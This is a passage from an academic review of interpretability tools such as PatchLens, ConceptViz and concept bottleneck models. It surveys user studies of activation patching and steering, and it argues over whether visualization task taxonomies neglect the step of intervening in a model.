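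### Readers who wanted to intervene

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B in a programming notebook, so they could read activations but not change them. They worked through a tutorial and then explored a question of their own.

Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found behaviour that might be worth investigating. One student, looking for gender stereotypes in the middle layers, gave the model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

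The reading could not show whether "steward" influenced the answer, and the students noticed this kind of limit. One called the logit lens "only a partial view". When asked what they would want in a tool, several described a way to test whether the model uses the information the lens reveals, so Lincroft and colleagues added patching to PatchLens.

The workshop is the most direct evidence that people need intervention, because the students asked for it before anyone had given them a control to try. But the evidence comes from a few people at one AI summer school.

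The students found designing an experiment harder than using the logit lens. They could pose a question and write a single prompt, but they struggled to plan a set of tests that would support a general conclusion. The student with the "pilot" prompt did not know how to generalise from that result to the model's usual behaviour. Another student tested for rhyme with a "roses are red" verse, but the model ranked a common word that didn't rhyme above the rhyming one, so the student had to rewrite the prompt to get the intended contrast.

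### From suspecting a cause to testing it

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues report interviews with eight machine learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used activation steering. They thought aloud in sessions of about 40 minutes while looking for faults in versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one.

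Participants began each task without steering. They saw the model's prediction and a ranked list of internal components, with example images that activate each one. The ranking used a gradient estimate of how much each component contributed to the prediction, so at this stage participants were reading derived data.

The researchers then enabled the same slider as in the melanoma example, which scales a component's activation from zero to double. Because the slider multiplies, it has no effect on a component whose activation is zero. Users can strengthen or weaken something the model has detected, but they can't insert something it hasn't detected, which a patch would allow.

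Without steering, all eight participants looked for associations between components and the mistake. With steering, all eight completed at least one test in which they made a change and judged the result. Six stated a hypothesis first. One expected that weakening a certain component would make the prediction jump to "CEO", and it did.

The participants' reasons for trusting the explanations changed too. Before steering, two expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Three also wanted outside evidence, such as results on a full test set.

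Seven participants suppressed components they suspected of causing the mistake, while only two amplified components they wanted the model to use. One did both, first suppressing the response to text and then strengthening features related to bananas. This lowered "zebra" from 72% to 11% and raised "banana" to 80%. Labarta and colleagues think the interface may have encouraged suppression, because it ranked components by their contribution to the wrong answer.

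Everyone corrected both faults, but not everyone found the cause:

| Outcome | Words on the picture | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average attempts needed | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Three of the 16 corrections came from people who had not identified the component. One of them had not recognised the fault either, but corrected the prediction on the fourth attempt by changing components and watching the results. Correcting a prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone understands why it was wrong.

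The study also can't show how much of the change in reasoning came from steering. Every participant worked with attributions first and steering second, and Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that practice with the task and the interface may explain some of the change. The gender task always came last, which may be why it took fewer attempts. Both faults were fairly easy to guess from the pictures, and one participant asked for a case that they could not have worked out alone.

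Only one participant understood that the slider multiplies an activation. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another compared it to fine-tuning, which is further training. Someone with either belief could think they have repaired the model when they have changed only one run on one picture. Three participants warned that correcting individual predictions does not show that a change works generally, and another suggested displaying a score for the change's effect on the whole model.

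### High ratings for a steering view

*ConceptViz* reports a study with 12 computer science students who had taken part in language model research and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated the tool on a five-point scale and gave interviews.

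The ratings don't show that steering was more useful than reading. The steering view and the view for choosing which layer to search both scored 4.58 on average, and the other four views scored between 4.42 and 4.50. One student did call the steering view the best-designed part of the system.

The students' ratings don't show that they reached correct conclusions. Students rated how far they agreed that the steering view let them observe a feature's causal impact on the model's output, and a student who had misread that impact could still have agreed strongly. The study had no comparison tool, and the paper doesn't report how many students found a suitable feature.

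Two worked examples in the same paper show that other checks can reveal things that steering might not. In the plant example, steering had the effect the feature's label suggested. But an expert found that one of the stored texts that activated the feature used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature was responding at least partly to the word itself.

The other example involved two features that both responded to superhero names. The expert entered new text, found that one of them also responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, and concluded that it represented characters from entertainment franchises. Neither discovery needed an intervention, since the expert made the first by reading stored examples and the second by running the model on new text.

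### Five problems for beginners

From the workshop and earlier research, Lincroft and colleagues identified five challenges in adapting these techniques for people without a technical background:

1. Activations have no readable form, and the usual heat maps assume skills that beginners may lack. Ten of the 13 workshop students had little or no familiarity with heat maps.
2. An intervention is only one part of an experiment, which also needs preparation and interpretation.
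3. An informative result can look like a malfunction, as when a patch leaves the answer unchanged.
4. A result does not reveal its own limits, so a beginner can easily read too much into one patch.
5. The model under inspection behaves differently from a familiar chatbot. The students were confused that it predicts a next token at every position in the prompt.

Only the first challenge is mainly about how to draw data. The next three concern the work before and after an intervention, so just adding "intervene" to a task list would not draw attention to them.

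Most of the support in PatchLens addresses these challenges. Its guided activities supply the hypothesis and interpretation for a user's first experiments, then gradually leave more of this work to the user. Users can request increasingly specific hints, the last of which gives a working setup. Results appear beside an explanation of what the technique can't establish, because Lincroft and colleagues expect users to overlook an earlier warning.

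Ten philosophy students from a later year of the summer school tried the first complete version. After a short introduction from an instructor, they had two hours with the tool and a worksheet. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their scores averaged 51.9 and ranged from 32.5 to 75; the usual benchmark for acceptable usability is 68. With so few respondents, the average is better evidence that the tool had usability problems than a measure of how serious they were.

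The comments were more informative. The students couldn't navigate the tool without outside help, and several had forgotten the difference between the logit lens and patching, which the introduction had covered. The distinction between reading and intervening is evidently easy to forget, even right after hearing it explained. Two students lost confidence in the tool after a bug caused a stray space at the end of a prompt to produce misleading output.

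Lincroft and colleagues fixed the bug, moved the guidance into the tool and expanded the explanations of the two techniques. They turned down a request to let users patch several locations at once because they wanted to keep the concept simple, so PatchLens users can't check for backup components by changing them together.

### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a widely used website that teaches the parts of a transformer. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 in the browser and lets users edit the text and some of the settings for choosing the next word, but they can't patch activations. Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to one of the tools. After exclusions, there were 32 people in the PatchLens group and 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. Everyone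 answered 13 multiple-choice questions after using their tool.

PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a lead of 2.78 questions for Transformer Explainer to a lead of 0.34 for PatchLens. The result is inconclusive, but it is evidence against a large advantage for PatchLens in this test.

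Several details could have affected the gap. A quarter of it came from one question, which used the term "weights" that the PatchLens tutorial did not teach. Transformer Explainer users also started out more interested in AI. When the researchers put back six people they had excluded, the gap shrank to 0.54 questions.

Even a clear result would have revealed little about intervention, because no question was about what a patch shows. The questions covered only material that either tool could teach, such as whether a chatbot produces its reply one token at a time.

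The two groups differed, however, in how often they wrote prompts from scratch. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users did so, writing 78 prompts in total, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users, who wrote one.

Patching may have contributed little to this. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial supplied 18 examples, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. The figures also count only prompts, so they show that people experimented with the model's input but not how often they changed its activations.

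Many of the new prompts followed the tutorial's patterns. One tutorial prompt, "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", demonstrates that the model has only the information in the prompt. A participant rewrote it to ask about a favourite kind of pet, then asked the model for their mother's name, which they claimed to have mentioned the day before. Fourteen people built their own arithmetic patterns after seeing one. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people's exploration depends more on the kinds of question a tool has shown them how to ask than on what it permits. If so, including a control patch in the tutorial might lead people to run their own controls, though the study did not test this.

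PatchLens users reported slightly lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. The other three measures of experience showed no clear difference. Both tools scored below the usability benchmark, with PatchLens at 59.1.

The two groups also had different complaints. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble with the controls, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. One PatchLens user had spent a long time dragging cells and didn't think the patch had ever worked. Unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge bothered 45% of Transformer Explainer users but only about 10% of PatchLens users.

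PatchLens users showed some signs of overconfidence. They rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group rated theirs (3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30) but answered fewer questions correctly (57% compared with 67%). Lincroft and colleagues treat this pattern as descriptive, since the differences could be due to chance.

The survey also had people rate their agreement that they could explain why a model had given one response and not another, which is closer to the purpose of patching. Agreement rose for more PatchLens users than Transformer Explainer users, but the comparison between groups was again inconclusive. The ratings also measured people's confidence in their explanations, not whether the explanations were right.

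### Does changing an internal value improve people's answers?

Experiments with concept bottleneck models come closer to answering this. Such a model first estimates whether certain named concepts are present in an input, such as a striped chest on a bird. It then predicts a label from those concepts alone. If $g$ finds the concepts in the input $x$ and $f$ turns them into a label, the original prediction and the one after a user's change are

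$$y = f(g(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{y} = f(\tilde{c})$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the edited list of concepts. Editing a concept is an intervention, but it is easier to interpret than a patch in a language model, because the user already knows what each value is supposed to represent.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, randomly assigned 705 people to four levels of help. About half judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the rest told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right.

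| Help from the model | Correct answers, emails | Correct answers, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and read-only concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Editable concepts did not significantly improve on read-only ones in either task. One reason may be that about a third of the people who could edit a concept never did (61 of 173). Those who did edit were fairly good at choosing which concepts to change. In the bird task, people changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right.

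When Bogani and colleagues left out people who never edited, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86% in the bird task, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. The people who remained may have been more motivated, while the comparison group still included its less motivated members. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gain, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email task. They suggest that editing helps most when people find the task difficult and can easily check the concepts.

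An earlier study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), gave people sliders for the concepts. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 other people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Again, many people didn't use the sliders. Seven of the 12 medical participants did, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had them.

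When players used the sliders, they agreed with the model's advice more often (87% compared with 77%), but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Furby and colleagues see this as a sign that some players trusted the model too much.

The medical participants showed the opposite pattern. They agreed with the model's initial diagnosis on 66% of the images where they used a slider and 82% of those where they didn't. The model was right on 70% of the images overall. Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. Participants may also have used a slider because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

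Furby and colleagues counted 160 of the players' 243 slider changes as adjustments rather than clear corrections. Adjustments included setting a concept partway between absent and present and changing it repeatedly. Some players were probably exploring how the model made its decisions, but the study scored their blackjack moves and did not test what they had learned about the model.

### The comparison no study has made

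The studies measured different kinds of success, and the people in them had different alternatives to the intervention control.

| Study | What people could change | Comparison | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging images (8 people) | strength of a component | the same people, earlier, without steering | whether people found the cause and corrected the prediction |
| Searching for concepts (12) | strength of a feature | none | ratings and comments |
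| Learning about language models (61) | prompts and activations | a tool without patching | general knowledge of how models write |
| Emails and birds (705) | named concepts | read-only concepts, label only, or no help | whether people classified items correctly |
| Skin conditions and blackjack (116) | named concepts | for players only, versions without sliders | diagnoses and moves |

None of these studies compared how often people drew correct conclusions about a model with and without an intervention control. The image study came closest, because it recorded who identified the responsible component. But it had no separate group that continued without steering, and it did not score how far participants' claims went beyond their evidence.

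*Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025) tested people's beliefs about a model without letting them intervene. It compared an ordinary chatbot interface with one that used activations to predict a custom chatbot's traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the study could analyse. This suggests that people need help predicting a model's behaviour, but not that they need to change its activations.

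The effect of a task list on the resulting tool is also untested. ConceptViz includes checking a causal relationship among its tasks, but no one built a second version from a list without that task. The tool's good ratings could therefore be due to the task list, the quality of the drawing or its novelty.

A direct test would need two tools for the same model, one designed from a classical taxonomy and the other from a list that includes interventions, baselines and controls. *DimSteer* (2026) is a precedent for testing two interfaces on the same model. Its 16 participants revised drafts either by chatting with the model or by using adjustable style controls. In the PatchLens study, by contrast, one group used a model with 70 billion parameters and the other used GPT-2.

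The researchers would also need to know the right answers in advance. They could plant a known mechanism in the model, much as Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to theirs, and ask users what each component does. Some cases should include a patch that produces the expected answer through the wrong pathway. Users who stop at the first successful patch would get those cases wrong, so the results on those cases would show whether a tool designed with controls in mind leads people to run the extra test.

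## Whether the gap undermines taxonomy-guided design

No one has compared tools designed from different task lists, so the case that the gap harms design rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Designers choose views and controls from a task abstraction.
2. An abstraction built from a catalogue tends to leave out whatever the catalogue leaves out.
3. The standard catalogues leave out intervention.
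4. Interpretability researchers need to intervene.

If all four premises are true, designers who work from the catalogues will tend to build tools for observing models and neglect tools for experimenting on them. No single paper appears to make this whole argument. Munzner's nested model supports the idea that designers work from abstractions, and Joshi and colleagues explain why some claims about a model need interventions. The weakest premise is that tools inherit a catalogue's omissions, because hardly anyone has examined it directly.

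### Where designers get their tasks

Tasks are central to much of visualization theory. *User Tasks for Evaluation* (Rind, Aigner and colleagues, 2014) gives Shneiderman's list and the nested model as examples. It describes a designer restating users' problems to match a framework's categories.

Lincroft and colleagues also stated their goals for PatchLens before designing its controls. One goal was to show each activation as readable words at its place in the model, so that users could change an activation exactly where they had read it. The click and drag controls follow directly from that goal.

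However, this goal came from a workshop and earlier research, not from a taxonomy. Users can ask designers for things that no taxonomy mentions, as the philosophy students in the workshop did when they asked for a way to intervene.

Interviews are a safeguard, but they depend on what the users have experienced. These students had just spent a session using a technique that reads activations, and one complained that it only pointed to interesting behaviour. Someone who has never encountered that limit may describe only reading tasks, and a designer whose vocabulary covers only such tasks would have little reason to ask about others.

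Some designers don't write a task list. Brunello and colleagues give none for InTraVisTo, yet its users can replace part of an activation. The first premise therefore applies only to designers who follow something like the nested model.

### Whether designers can use the catalogues

Catalogues could hardly distort designs if designers found them too confusing to use. *Bridging From Goals to Tasks with Design Study Analysis Reports*, by Lam, Tory and Munzner, gives some evidence that designers do find them too confusing. Munzner also co-wrote one of these catalogues, the *Multi-Level Typology*.

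Lam and her co-authors recorded an hour-long session in which a data blogger explored a dataset about Burning Man festival attendees. They first tried to label each line of the transcripts from this session and a similar one, using terms from Munzner's later version of the typology and from the design space by Schulz and colleagues. They kept losing track and gave up. The labelling worked only after they identified what the blogger was trying to achieve in each part of the session.

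A former student of one of them had similar trouble when he tried to use the *Multi-Level Typology* to improve a dashboard for HIV researchers. He found terms such as "search" and "query" confusing and did not understand how the typology was organized.

Lam and colleagues concluded that low-level actions are hard to interpret without a higher-level goal. To identify such goals, they reviewed 287 InfoVis conference papers and kept 20 in which real users analysed real data. They divided these analyses into 81 units and sorted them into nine goals, such as Discover Observation, Compare Entities and Evaluate Hypothesis. The goals range from exploring to confirming, and most apply either to one group of records or to several.

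The student found this list much easier to use. The HIV researchers wanted to know how the two fastest-growing clusters of cases in a region differed. The student recognized this as a Compare Entities task and added support for it to the dashboard.

This episode is the best available evidence for the second premise. If a term on a list can lead a designer to support a task, its absence could lead a designer to miss one. But the episode involves one designer, whose former adviser had recommended the list, and nobody knows what he would have built without it.

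The lists also come with warnings against treating them as complete. Lam and colleagues call their framework "necessarily incomplete" and invite others to add to it. That helps a designer who already suspects something is missing, but it does not tell anyone what to look for. Rind and colleagues cite an older warning from human-computer interaction that designers who rely carelessly on tasks may just rebuild users' current routines in the new system.

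### Five recent tools

A more direct check is to look at where designers of interpretability tools say their tasks came from. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 show some of the variety, though they were not chosen at random and are far too few to represent the field.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, which maps the features inside a language model. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking the descriptions that other language models write for such features.

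| Tool | Source of the tasks or goals | Is intervention among them? |
|---|---|---|
| InTraVisTo | no task list | no list, but users can alter activations |
| ConceptViz | a literature review and existing interpretability tools | yes, one of six tasks |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | questions about how features are organized | no |
| DECODE | established ways of checking features by hand | no |
| PatchLens | a workshop, earlier research and the techniques themselves | yes |

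Three of the five tools let users intervene. None of the papers names a visualization task taxonomy as the source of its tasks or goals.

The sample can't show whether a catalogue's omissions carry over into tools, because it includes no designers who had used a catalogue. It does suggest that the argument may apply to few interpretability tools, because their designers take their tasks from interpretability research. A catalogue could still have influenced these designers indirectly, through their training or older tools they had studied, even if their papers don't mention one.

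Until recently, tools for inspecting models seem to have been mostly read-only. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) describes expert systems as letting users inspect attention patterns, hidden states or neuron activations in detail. *ConceptViz* divides earlier visual tools for language models into those that display the model's internals and those that let users change the input and study the output. Neither group includes tools for changing the internals. In 2025, Brunello and colleagues knew of no other graphical tool that let users modify activations.

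But a simpler explanation than the influence of taxonomies is that running a model on demand takes a lot of computation. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a tool running in the user's browser can handle only a small model, while a tool that shows stored results from a large model doesn't let the user run the model. PatchLens avoids this choice by relying on NDIF, though they acknowledge that not every project can do so. Brunello and colleagues trace the flow of information through a model with a formula based on the sizes of its vectors, partly because patching experiments would take too much computation.

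Designers also began adding interventions without waiting for a new general taxonomy, as the seven steering and editing tools in Huang and colleagues' list show.

### A missing term in a newer catalogue

The third premise holds only for the step of changing a model and running it again, since the general taxonomies can already describe the results. The framework by Lam and colleagues has no such step, even though it includes goals for explaining and confirming, and one of its goals is called Identify Main Cause. In their example, an analyst notices a spike in failed airline bookings, finds that one airline accounts for the most failures, and then finds that one travel agent accounts for most of that airline's failures. The output of this goal is the "dominant attribute" that explains the observation, here the travel agent. But the agent may simply handle most of the airline's bookings. To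 find out whether the agent was causing the failures, someone would have to send the same bookings through another agent.

Another of their examples is very close to an ablation. A computational linguist compared the output of three programs for analysing document structure, one with a feature switched off. That version missed certain relationships in the text, so the linguist concluded that the feature was essential.

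Lam and colleagues classify the linguist's comparison as Explain Differences, which means finding how groups of records differ. They put a football analysis under the same goal. A journalist noticed that a Real Madrid defender had made 33 passes in one match and 48 in another, and attributed the difference partly to where the matches took place. But the two matches differed in many other ways, and nobody could replay the first one in a different stadium. The shared label doesn't show that the linguist, who could rerun the program with only one thing changed, had much stronger evidence about the cause.

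Lam and colleagues started with a separate goal called Parameter Optimization, which would have been closer to re-running a model. They merged it into Identify Main Cause because they saw it as a series of diagnoses and fixes, but they say more material might justify separating it again. Brehmer and Munzner had probably done something similar when they folded "perform simulations" into *derive*. In both cases, researchers classified work that involves re-running a system under a term that also fits fixed data.

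Their sources made a term for intervention less likely. They used only InfoVis papers and found no extensive use of machine learning or statistics in the analyses. A catalogue built from published tools tends to reflect what those tools do, so the lack of intervention in older tools may have caused the gap in the catalogues, rather than the reverse.

### Who needs to intervene

Not every interpretability tool needs an intervention control. Kim and colleagues designed DECODE for researchers who have to judge thousands of features before anyone relies on them. The users have three tasks:

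- decide whether two similar features split a single concept arbitrarily
- decide whether the written description of a feature matches the text that activates it
- work out whether a bad description is the fault of the feature or of the language model that wrote it

All three are about stored features, texts and descriptions. Three experts used DECODE in a case study with 16,384 features. At that scale, the main difficulty is deciding which features to look at, and a steering control would not help much with that.

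Reading can also produce good hypotheses. Before Brunello and colleagues injected an "8" into the model that was reversing digits, they found the missing digit in the output of one component near the end of the network. They guessed that a fault around layer 29 had kept it from reaching the answer. Without that clue, they would have had little idea where to inject an 8.

The problem is treating the hypothesis as a finding. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers use visualization at every stage of an investigation, from forming initial ideas to validating results. It also warns that people can generalize too far from a visualization and need further experiments to support their claims.

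In SAE Semantic Explorer, for example, Yan and colleagues set out to study whether similar features have similar meanings, whether the features reflect categories that people use, and how their arrangement changes from layer to layer. A read-only tool can answer these questions because they are about stored vectors. But Yan and colleagues also noticed that features for everyday concepts form one dense mass in the early layers, split into two large clusters in the middle and merge again later. They take this to suggest that the model starts with general representations, specializes them and then combines them into abstractions. The maps alone can't establish this claim about how the model processes information. Even the pattern depends partly on how the features are drawn, since a second view in the same tool showed many smaller clusters in the middle layers.

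The fourth premise is therefore true of researchers who want to explain how a model produces its output, but not of everyone who uses an interpretability tool. Those researchers also don't have to intervene in the tool they use for reading, because they can form a hypothesis in a visual tool and test it with a few lines of code.

That arrangement is reasonable for programmers. But the students in the PatchLens workshop, who worked in a programming notebook, had to read technical documentation and combine several commands even for simple questions. If a visual tool doesn't offer an intervention, people like them may not intervene at all.

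### Is the gap serious, harmless or local?

The strongest reason to call the gap serious is that researchers also use tasks to evaluate tools. Rind and colleagues point out that tasks determine what test users do in an experiment and how observers label what people do in the field. If an evaluation uses the same vocabulary as the design, it could miss the same things. Brehmer and Munzner planned to use their typology to label behaviour in observational studies. An observer who labelled a PatchLens session this way would probably record a patch as *produce* and *derive*. The totals would not show whether the user had run ten experiments or made ten calculations from stored data.

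The *ConceptViz* study shows how an evaluation can overlook intervention. Participants could complete the task by searching and reading, and *From Attribution to Action* points out that the study did not investigate how steering affected their understanding of the model or their trust in it.

Yet steering is on the task list for ConceptViz, so a gap in a catalogue can't be the whole explanation. Rind and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the difficulty whatever the list contains. They distinguish a problem, which is a question the user wants to answer, from an action, which is a step towards answering it, and they prefer to give test users problems. An evaluator could ask, "Does the model use this information when it chooses the city?" and see whether anyone decides to patch.

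Others could argue that the gap is harmless because three of the five tools support intervention and none of the papers credits a taxonomy for its tasks. A weaker argument is that a taxonomy describes what people do and doesn't tell designers what to build. Lam and colleagues come closest to this view, offering their framework as a "thinking aid" that adds to existing classifications and doesn't replace them. But Brehmer and Munzner hoped that their typology would "prescribe and inform design", and Rind and colleagues also count prescription among the uses of task frameworks.

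A third position is that the gap is local and a specialized taxonomy would fill it. Brehmer and Munzner encourage specialized lists, and Sedlmair and colleagues wrote their own terms for simulations when the general ones did not fit. Judging by the five papers, a list for interpretability should also appear in the interpretability literature, because a designer who finds tasks by reading interpretability papers and trying existing tools may never see a list published only in the visualization literature.

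In *Beyond Tasks*, Edge, Henry Riche and colleagues (2017) argue that low-level taxonomies leave out who the user is, what the work is for and its setting. Adding another verb to a taxonomy would not solve this problem. Their alternative has six parts: the people involved, the products they want, the capabilities of their tools, the context, the rules and the roles.

This scheme was applied to visual analytics in general, not to interpretability, but some important parts of an experiment would fit it naturally. Patching would be a capability, the requirement to run a control before making a causal claim would be a rule, and checking someone else's claim would be a role. A list of verbs that included *intervene* could still omit the requirement for a control.

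For now, the evidence fits the local position best. Simulation researchers have filled a similar gap, and several designers of interpretability tools have included intervention without relying on a general taxonomy. The concern about evaluation is still plausible, but the one clear example has another explanation.

### How to tell the positions apart

The most direct test would be to vary the task list that teams of designers work from. Every team would get the same interviews with interpretability researchers and free access to the same model, so that computing cost would not decide the result. One group of teams would use a general typology, a second would use the same typology with added terms for re-running a model, baselines and controls, and a third would have no list. Each team would design a prototype and write the tasks for a user study of it.

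Judges who didn't know which list a team had used would then check whether the user can change something inside the model and run it again, whether the original run stays visible, and whether the user can run a control.

| Position | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Serious | Teams with the general typology include fewer interventions than teams with the extended list, in both their prototypes and their user studies |
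| Harmless | The list makes no difference |
| Local | The extended list improves the prototypes, but the user studies cover intervention whichever list a team used |

If the researchers in the interviews ask for a patching control, every team may provide one. Half the teams could therefore receive interviews in which the researchers only describe what they want to find out. If the general typology reduced interventions only in that half, talking to users would make up for the gap whenever users know what to ask for.

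The test would also need many teams. Suppose that 40% of the teams with the general typology and 80% of those with the extended list included an intervention. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference this large, the researchers would need about 23 teams per list, or 69 for all three, before splitting them by interview. A design course could supply that many student teams, although experienced designers might depend less on a list.

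A longer list could also lead teams to add controls that nobody needs. Some teams should design for users who, like those of DECODE, only have to judge stored descriptions. Those teams shouldn't add patching just because it is on the list.
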